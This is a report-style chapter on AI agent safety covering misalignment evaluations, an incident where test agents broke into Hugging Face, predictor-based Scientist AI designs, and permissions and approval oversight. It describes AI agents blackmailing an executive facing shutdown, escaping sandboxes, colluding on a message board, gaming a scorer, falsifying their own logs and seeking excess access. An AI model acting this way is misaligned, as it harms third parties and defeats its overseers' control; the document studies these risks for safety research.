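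Agents also differ in whether they disclose their unrequested actions. In 2026 Anthropic tested models for covert sabotage in a fictional research project at an AI company. Covert sabotage means that a model secretly changes the work instead of refusing or raising its concerns. Several models intervened without authorisation but disclosed it. The project's owner can reverse a change that the agent reports, but a hidden one may go into the next version of the system.

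### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known test of unrequested harm is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, June 2025), which had 16 models from several developers handle a fictional company's email. In the main experiment, the model had a business goal that the company was about to abandon. It read in the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon.

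Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals was enough to produce blackmail in some models. With neither present, the models didn't blackmail him. Instructions not to do such things reduced blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

The rates apply to a situation that the researchers built to produce blackmail. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Lynch explaining that if a model proposed to email the chief executive, the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that the chief executive was on a plane and unreachable. They kept removing options like this. The 96% rate for Claude Opus 4 is therefore how often it chose blackmail once the alternatives had been removed, not an estimate of how often an email assistant would blackmail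 anyone.

### When a model suspects a test

In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

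This makes a single rate hard to interpret. If the model takes the scenario as real in a share r of runs, the overall rate is

0.551r + 0.065(1 − r)

The test result is 50% when r = 0.9 and 11% when r = 0.1. A later model could look much safer only because it was better at spotting tests.

The gap doesn't prove that suspicion caused the restraint, though. The researchers didn't assign the belief at random, and careful reasoning in a run may lead the model both to notice that the plot is implausible and to decide against blackmail. The model's choice might also be driven by something other than what it says about the situation.

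Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they will be scored, which it calls metagaming, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that this is partly due to what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that thinks the test is a hacking puzzle might treat a warning as part of the puzzle. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in production, so the test was of some use for comparing models even though its rates didn't match those in production.

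Researchers can avoid the problem by studying real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched recorded coding sessions for agents that created a false impression of success. It found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. At 1.9%, a team that ran 100 independent sessions would have an 85% chance of at least one severe case of evasion. The data can't be used to rank models, because nobody controlled which model got which job. Real sessions also seldom include the dangerous opportunities that staged tests are built around.

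### The comparison with signing apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, criticises research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and compares it with the ape-language studies of the 1970s. Researchers then were excited by the prospect of talking to chimpanzees and took anecdotes about signing as evidence of language. According to passages quoted by Transformer, the paper found that many scheming studies rely on anecdotes, "lack hypotheses and control conditions", have weak theoretical grounds and attract exaggerated interpretations.

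The complaint about controls is weaker against the blackmail study, which compared versions with and without the threat and the conflict. The complaint about interpretation is stronger, because headlines reported that AI resorts to blackmail when told it will be removed, and most left out that the researchers had set out to make it do so. Lynch defended the study as a deliberately shocking demonstration to educate people about the risks. That is a legitimate purpose, but a demonstration shows only that a behaviour is possible under some conditions, which both sides could accept.

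The important disagreement is over whether agents take seriously harmful actions outside staged scenarios. In 2025 there was little evidence either way.

### AISI's tests in 2026

Some of the later evidence comes from AISI, which reported in July 2026 that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs. The actions occurred in 10 of the runs, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14% if the runs were independent.

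The 19 actions were clustered in 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been spread at random, they would have affected about 18 runs. Perhaps an agent that has taken one unauthorised action is more likely to take another, or perhaps a few tasks encouraged such actions more than the rest. Either way, the number of affected runs is a better guide to how often an agent goes wrong than the number of actions.

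A second AISI test, which had a more serious outcome, checked whether an agent would carry out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment. Such an attack compromises software that other people then install. The whole environment was simulated. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was tested with OpenAI's usual filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off.

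The rate of completed attacks is the rate of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed, so Astra's rate being 4.6 times Sol's doesn't show how much more inclined it was to attack. If both models had tried in 35% of runs, success rates of 83% for Astra and 18% for Sol would produce these results with no difference in inclination. Completed attacks matter most for estimating how much damage to expect, while attempts matter more to a developer checking whether training made the model's tendencies worse.

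### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For METR's investigation, two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

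The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents built on several models. Most of the activity in the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

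The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. On July 8, one of them left a request for help on a shared internal system, and others found it and replied. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. They also regained access to the internet, as earlier agents had done during training. On July 11 the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 joined the attack.

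OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of servers, obtained limited private data and got credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. Agents then targeted OpenAI's network. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and agents gained full control of a research cluster the same day. On July 20, OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack.

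The share of agents that misbehaved depends on which agents are counted. The 1,200 on the message board were a small minority of those launched. But METR found that of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined the attack. Agents that never came across the board had no chance to join, so the share of all launched agents understates how prone agents are to misbehave. The 90% figure overstates it for agents in general, because those on the board had already gone outside their instructions by using it.

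### What the agents were after

Both accounts attribute the attack to attempts to pass the test, but they describe the agents' aim differently. OpenAI says a primary driver was attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online. Hugging Face gives a similar account. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

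METR's explanation fits the attack itself better, and some of OpenAI's own evidence supports it. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board, so they already had what they needed to answer. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They then attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

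The agents already had the answers and continued because of a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would judge them, so hiding the answers better might not have been enough to stop them.

Most of them were also working on tasks they may have had no way to solve. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Some of the unsolved tasks were impossible because of errors in the test, and the agents seldom gave up.

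Seeking a higher score doesn't explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. They did so because the results would help the others cheat. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI describes one case in which an agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents read the same board and declined to take part.

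So the tendency to attack depended heavily on context, much as goal drift did in the stock-trading experiments. OpenAI later built a propensity test from the incident, measuring how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's scaffold and standing instructions, even though its weights are the same. Testing the bare model could therefore greatly overstate how often customers would see such behaviour, while testing the product would have missed what happened inside the company.

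Training had probably strengthened the tendency. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour.

### How contrived were the scenarios?

The attack is evidence against one part of Summerfield and colleagues' criticism. Hundreds of agents did serious harm to other companies' systems, though nobody had requested it or tried to provoke it. After July 2026, it is no longer reasonable to dismiss unauthorised action as something that appears only in scenarios written by researchers.

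It also makes the blackmail study look less artificial in one respect. Lynch and colleagues removed the harmless options one by one until only a harmful one was left. ExploitGym accidentally created a similar situation by giving tasks with no legitimate solution to agents that rarely stopped trying. Broken tasks, missing permissions and contradictory instructions are common in ordinary work too.

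In other respects the staged scenarios were a poor guide. The blackmail study tested a single model facing replacement, whereas the agents in July were trying to satisfy a scorer and encouraging one another. A developer who had tested only for self-preservation could have got a perfect result and learned nothing about this risk. The agents' awareness that they were taking a test didn't protect anyone either, because it led them to target the scorer.

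CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that models in staged tests have concealed their abilities, weakened oversight and used coercion, but that no study has shown a deployed frontier model to have a lasting objective incompatible with human safety or control. The Hugging Face attack doesn't show this either. It happened during an evaluation with reduced safeguards and mostly involved a model that was never released. The evidence points to a badly generalised habit of chasing scores. That habit still caused a serious intrusion, so the absence of a hostile goal is only mildly reassuring.

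### Whether the record understates the risk

One way to judge the risk is to collect observed misbehaviour and ask what the collection might be missing. The public record is incomplete. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 incidents since 2022, while OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. A database may count many related cases as one incident, but totals like these depend on what companies choose to disclose and how they count it.

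If AI systems concealed some of their unauthorised actions, the record of incidents would be biased as well as incomplete. Suppose there are 40 clumsy incidents and 40 careful ones, and people notice 90% of the clumsy ones but only 10% of the careful ones. The record would then contain 36 clumsy incidents and 4 careful ones, so careful misbehaviour would appear to make up a tenth of all incidents instead of half.

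So far, agents seem to hide their misbehaviour badly. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) notes that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the agents' reasoning and in system logs. But he argues that this evidence is useful only if agents can't alter it, and that developers should protect the software that records it as carefully as any other security system. At least 20% of the Hugging Face agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying some entries. The falsified entries METR found were small trials, and in the reasoning it examined, the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. METR says more extensive falsification would have been harder to detect.

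People can also miss evidence in plain view. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp the significance of either, and the tests resumed.

In July 2026 METR proposed that independent researchers investigate such incidents. As The Decoder describes the proposal, investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also examine whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and check whether the developer's planned remedies address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

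METR's work at OpenAI covered only part of this. Its agreement excluded whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, and how training had produced the behaviour. A record of past incidents is most likely to mislead on these points. The investigators also could not run the main model themselves, and there was so much material that they relied for much of the reading on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

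METR has also tried to assess the risk without waiting for an incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. "Means" covers the harmful actions agents are able to take, which is closer to capability than to affordances. Motive is whether they might attempt such actions, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR published the report in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack.

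A conclusion about a model's motives depends on how well the tests would detect hidden ones. Redwood Research argues that neither capability tests nor auditing exercises, in which investigators search for a flaw planted in a model, strongly support developers' and evaluators' claims about how reliable their assessments are. Its examples include METR's risk report and Anthropic's conclusion, held with only moderate confidence, that Claude Mythos Preview probably has no unknown dangerous tendencies. Redwood also allows that a misaligned goal might survive training only if the model has strong covert abilities, in which case evidence that models lack those abilities would make hidden goals less likely.

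Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises a different objection, that outside testers usually see only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier, so no test of the finished model could have caught it. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself and so stands to benefit, but OpenAI's account of the training run supports its point about timing.

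Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes that evaluators check four claims about attempts by a model to undermine its developer's controls: that training didn't reward them, that strong tests found no tendency toward them, that none occurred during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind them. The claim about internal use depends on the claim about monitoring, because a log with no recorded attempts is weak evidence if nobody knows what monitoring would miss.

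Most outside assessments still have much less access than that. Companies in METR's pilot could withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their private information, and METR says it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. Reviewers who have only a company's own report can check its reasoning but cannot find incidents that the report omits.

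## Using predictors in place of agents

If testers can't reliably find out what an agent is inclined to do, a developer could instead build a system that only answers questions and let people act on the answers. Such a system might be very intelligent and still have no goals to test. Critics doubt that it would remain without goals or that people would choose it over an agent.

### Tools and agents

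In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI. In his account, both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user with its likely effects and some alternatives.

Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that such a program may misinterpret a question but has no reason to trick anyone, because it has no overall aim. He thought general AI could work this way and would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent. For the `auth.ts` repair, such a tool would print the proposed edit and a developer would decide whether to apply it.

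The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists several ways a tool could still do harm. A person who checks every answer will sometimes miss a dangerous one, and people check less as they come to trust the tool. A summary may leave out a drawback that matters to people. Even Google Maps changes traffic, because so many drivers follow its directions.

Like an agent, Karnofsky's tool searches for the highest-scoring action. A thorough search can turn up a harmful plan whether or not the program carries it out. A stricter design would drop this search and only estimate probabilities.

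### Theories and probabilities

Bengio and colleagues proposed such a design, called Scientist AI, in 2025. They describe agency as resting on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions a system can take. Scientist AI keeps intelligence, removes goal-directedness and limits affordances to reporting probabilities. Its world model generates theories about what causes what, and its inference machine uses them to answer questions.

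Each theory is a set of statements in ordinary or formal language. The world model weights a theory T as follows:

weight of T ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(data | T)

This favours theories that are short and fit the data. If two theories explain the data equally well and one is 10 bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The world model keeps every theory that remains plausible. Ordinary training, by contrast, can settle on any one of several equally good explanations, which is dangerous if they disagree about whether an action is safe.

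The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. Ideally, this is an average over all the theories, with weights that add up to 1:

P(Y | X) = Σ (weight of T) × P(Y | X, T)

The exact calculation would take far too long. Bengio and colleagues use wet grass to show why. It is easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining, but estimating how likely it is to be raining if the grass is wet requires considering snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause. A neural network therefore learns to approximate the answer. The world model can generate as many training examples for the network as the available computing power allows, so more computing power should bring the answers closer to the correct ones even without new data.

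The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a plan or a persistent goal. In theory, each question also has only one correct answer, given the machine's data and initial assumptions. For example, there is one correct probability that a certain edit will fix a program's tests. A chatbot asked about the same code could give many acceptable replies, and training may have made it more likely to give those that please the user.

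Any answer to a question with an impossible premise would satisfy the training objective, because the probability of Y given X is P(X and Y)/P(X), which becomes 0/0 when X can't happen. Bengio and colleagues want the system to reject questions whose premises are contradictory or extremely unlikely.

Scientist AI is also meant to learn what is true, not just what people say. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper that treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider safety system, gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. The training data would record that the company made this claim, and the system would separately estimate whether the product is safe. A language model trained on the same statement would learn to produce similar statements.

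### A proof about training

A real network only approximates the correct probabilities, and its errors could happen to steer people toward harm. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose errors do this.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains why training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. (LawZero is a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI.) The paper gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast the World Cup accurately. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. If developers selected a predictor by how its published forecasts turned out, they might favour one that used the same trick. They therefore have to train it on a fixed set of past data. Later observations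 can go into the data for a future version.

This rule doesn't solve the problem of forecasts that affect what they predict, such as the election forecast that would be accurate at either 20% or 80%. In the 2026 design, the predictor estimates what would happen if the scaffold published each number, and the scaffold chooses which one to publish by an explicit rule that people can audit. The choice still affects who wins, but it no longer happens inside the model.

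Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also define indifference to consequences mathematically, using symmetry. For example, a number might start at 0 and move up or down by 1 at each step, with the published forecast influencing the direction. To steer the number toward +5, a forecaster would have to favour upward moves at 0. An indifferent forecaster can't do that, because up and down are mirror images, so any pull toward +5 must be matched by an equal pull toward −5. The definition doesn't rule out steering toward 0, which is its own mirror image.

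Their main theorem concerns "dangerous" predictors, meaning those that would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. At every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

If we group randomly initialised predictors by how far they are from the correct answers overall, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

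The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severe harm to 100 users requires the predictor to wrongly approve 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

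They call this figure illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The true share could be far larger because a single flaw can cause many mistakes. For example, a predictor that failed to recognise slow emotional manipulation might approve all 10,000 replies. If one in 1,000 predictors had that flaw, R would be around 0.001.

Nobody can compute C or R directly. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues add that the network might hold beliefs it can't express as statements, a problem their design only partly solves.

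Scientist AI has little experimental evidence behind it so far. The one experiment among the papers on LawZero's research page tested existing language models instead, and found that they can detect when researchers disturb their internal activations, often with perfect accuracy. The software that would sort ordinary text into facts and claims still exists only as a list of requirements.

The design may also be expensive to try. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or differ significantly from the way leading models are usually trained. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale.

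### Blocking an agent's actions

Bengio and colleagues expect that people may build powerful agents anyway, so they also propose Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks each action before the scaffold carries it out. The guardrail estimates the probability of harm under each plausible reading of an instruction or safety rule. If the overall probability is above a limit, the scaffold blocks the action.

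Suppose that a user tells an agent to "clear out the old test data", and the agent proposes to delete a folder. The guardrail gives a weight of 0.7 to the reading that the user means the whole folder, in which case deleting it has a 0.001 probability of causing harm. It gives a weight of 0.3 to the reading that the user means only the outdated files, and under that reading the probability of harm is 0.2. The average is

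0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0607, or about 6.1%

With a limit of 5%, the scaffold blocks the action. A guardrail that considered only the likelier reading would have estimated a 0.1% risk and let the agent delete the folder. (All these numbers are invented.)

The decision depends heavily on the weights. If the second reading had a weight of 0.1, the average would be 2.1% and the action would pass. Bengio and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that blocks an action if any plausible reading makes it harmful. That rule would still protect the folder, but it would also stop more legitimate work, and someone would have to decide which readings are plausible.

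The 2026 version compares the risk of acting with the risk of holding back. It uses log-odds, L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and blocks an action if

L(probability of harm if the system acts) − L(probability of harm if it holds back) ≥ α

where α is the limit. If leaving the folder alone carries a 0.1% risk, deleting it raises the log-odds of harm by about 4.2. An action that raised the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in 10,000 would raise them by 4.6. The 5% limit would ignore the second action, while a log-odds limit strict enough to protect the folder would block both.

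The predictor's answers have to pass the same check. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

Comparing risks in this way assumes that holding back is the safe option, which may not be true of an agent that controls a ventilator, for example. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate treatment, and that the risks of individually acceptable actions can add up. An agent that took 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of harm, would stay under a 5% limit every time but have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. They suggest a risk budget for the whole sequence as one possible solution.

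*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves limits on what filters can do and concludes that Scientist AI couldn't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. Bengio and colleagues had already required the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, but the paper questions why anyone with such a guardrail would use the untrusted agent.

An untrusted agent might still contribute ideas, because judging a proposed action can be easier than finding a good one. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that the strongest guarantees might come from building the agent out of Scientist AI, which would make the untrusted agent unnecessary. In the short term, they would adapt existing language models as guardrails. Those models are less reliable and may have picked up human-like goals from the text they imitate, so this version would lose some of the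 safety that motivated the design. *AI Safety* recommends adding other, partly independent controls.

### Competition from agents

Gwern argues that people will prefer agents to tools because agents are both more useful and more intelligent. He says they are more useful partly because they don't have to wait for human decisions. If those decisions take up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only make the process twice as fast. People can also make the results worse. In chess played by teams of humans and programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

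The second claim is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run, so it can learn more from the same resources. Gwern adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only giving answers, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent learns when not to act. The argument is also only about performance, and a slightly more accurate agent is a worse choice than a tool if it sometimes attacks other companies' servers.

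Much of the second claim doesn't count against Scientist AI. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an input to focus on, and a predictor can make these without affecting the outside world. Bengio and colleagues also describe how their system could suggest experiments by estimating how much each one would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. People would then run the experiments they approved. This would be slower than letting an agent run them, so Gwern's point about speed still applies.

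The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build agents, but he sees tools and agents as specialised for different jobs. He expects most of the intelligence to come from very large models trained to predict static data, with a small addition to make them useful for a particular purpose. He says 99.9% of the computing power used to build GPT-3.5 went into training the underlying predictor.

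Later developments strongly support Gwern's claim about what people would choose. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, an online discussion from 2023, one participant credited Karnofsky with foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was holding up better, because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. Coding agents have since become ordinary products. This is good evidence that customers want agents, but it doesn't show that a predictor would be less safe or impossible to build.

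The evidence on where intelligence comes from is more mixed. Developers still start with a model that predicts text, as Barak's argument implies. But his figure describes an old model, and developers now also train models directly on the results of their actions. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar games may mean that agents need more than prediction learned from static data, though the ARC-AGI results aren't enough to establish this.

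### When the best plan is an agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI might recommend building an agent. Suppose people ask it for the best way to achieve some goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI, which may be more capable than anything else they own. For almost any goal, the best plan could then be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could simply lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so closely, that the tool was in effect making the decisions.

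One commenter objected that a tool with a finite task would finish it and stop, just as Google Maps doesn't send someone to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, but the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. He acknowledged that his argument clearly works only in a toy example, and that its relevance to real systems was an open question.

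The argument applies most directly to Karnofsky's kind of tool, which searches for the best action. Scientist AI only estimates probabilities, but a user could ask it to rate a thousand plans. If the plan most likely to succeed was to connect the system to the company's servers and let it run, an honest predictor would rate that plan highest. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for plans could bring back some of the risks of agents. The user would at least see what the plan involved and could reject it.

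The recent history of AI says little about Armstrong's argument, because developers decided to build agents without any tool having to suggest it.

### A predictor in a loop

The easiest way around the restriction is to query a predictor repeatedly and act on its answers. For `auth.ts`, a short program could list ten possible commands and use the predictor to estimate how likely the tests are to pass after each. It would then run the command with the highest estimate and repeat the process, adding each result to the next query to supply the memory that the inference machine lacks.

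An accurate predictor would make a better agent than a model that imitates people. In the earlier programmer example, a program that chose actions by their predicted probability of success would always read the file first, which the imitator often failed to do. The accuracy that makes a predictor trustworthy would therefore also make it more powerful if someone used it as an agent.

Later events support this objection more directly than any other. ReAct and the coding agents that followed it all run a text predictor in a loop.

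Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers. This works only if the person running the loop leaves the guardrail on, and someone with a copy of the weights could remove it. They accept that technical measures aren't enough and also call for laws and international treaties.

For deliberately built agents, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues want the goal to be in the scaffold's code, where others can inspect it, rather than in the weights. A developer could then read the goal, change it and see which probabilities led to each action. This would avoid much of the difficulty of inferring the goal from the agent's behaviour or activations. But the goal could still be a bad one. A program whose goal is to make tests pass could delete them unless a guardrail or a lack of permission stopped it.

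## Limits and human oversight for systems that act

Suppose that a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. About 300 invoices arrive by email every week. The agent reads them, matches each one to an order and sends the money through the company's bank. If it misreads an amount or believes a forged invoice, the company may never get the money back. (This example and its figures are invented.)

In the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed seven practices for such systems, including limits on what an agent can do, human approval, monitoring and a way to switch the agent off. They stressed that all seven together would not fully remove the risks of even 2023's AI systems, which could do far less than current agents.

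One practice is to test whether the agent is reliable enough for the job. Suppose the payments agent handles each invoice in four steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it handles about 96% of invoices correctly (0.99⁴) and gets about 12 a week wrong. The company needs ways to catch those mistakes or limit the damage.

### Permissions

Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its task requires. The payments agent needs to read invoices and orders and create payments to suppliers already on file. It doesn't need to add suppliers, change their bank details or raise its own spending limit, so the company can withhold those permissions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) warns that an agent given access to a bank account to make shopping more convenient could also drain it.

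Permissions limit what an agent is able to do, so they work regardless of what it is inclined to do. They matter because agents sometimes try to get more access than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where someone asked the company's coding agent to set up read-only access to billing. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automatic check stopped it.

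Narrow permissions take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. In the payments example, the agent would have to stop at every new supplier's first invoice until someone added the supplier to the file.

Many users grant broad permissions instead of approving each command. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

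Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent can also get around a limit by persuading someone else to act. If the payments agent can't change a supplier's bank details, it could email a colleague who can, without mentioning that the new details came from a suspicious message. The researchers suggested restricting agents to monitored channels, but doubted that existing sandboxes would contain very capable agents. OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 supported that doubt, because agents regained internet access during it.

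### Human approval

Some actions are too important to leave to an agent that is only usually right. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a large, irreversible financial transaction, which they think a person should authorise in advance. A company might require approval for every payment over $5,000. This takes staff time, and the agent has to wait whenever the approver is busy or asleep.

The approver never sees payments below the threshold. If 280 of the week's invoices are for less than $5,000, the agent could send up to $1.4 million without asking anyone. A forger who knew the threshold could also split a $20,000 bill into five bills of $4,000 each. A daily cap on the total of unapproved payments would limit both kinds of loss, though it would hold up genuine payments in a busy week.

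For larger payments, the approver has to know enough to judge the request. If the message shows only the supplier's name and the amount, the approver won't see that the bank details changed yesterday. Shavit and colleagues also worry that people who have to approve many actions will spend too little time on each and become a "rubber stamp". They ask whether minimum review times would help.

### What users of a coding agent approve

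Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched off all approval requests in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, which suggests that they pay more attention to some questions than to others. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

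In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", a setting in which software reviews each action instead of the user. It blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. These were the results:

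| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

The classifier stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands. If a command had needed the consent of both the classifier and the tester, the share stopped would have been 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those that it allowed, so they were least helpful where the classifier failed. (The second figure is rough, because the classifier allowed only 116 commands.)

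The comparison leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked everything would stop every dangerous command but be useless. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

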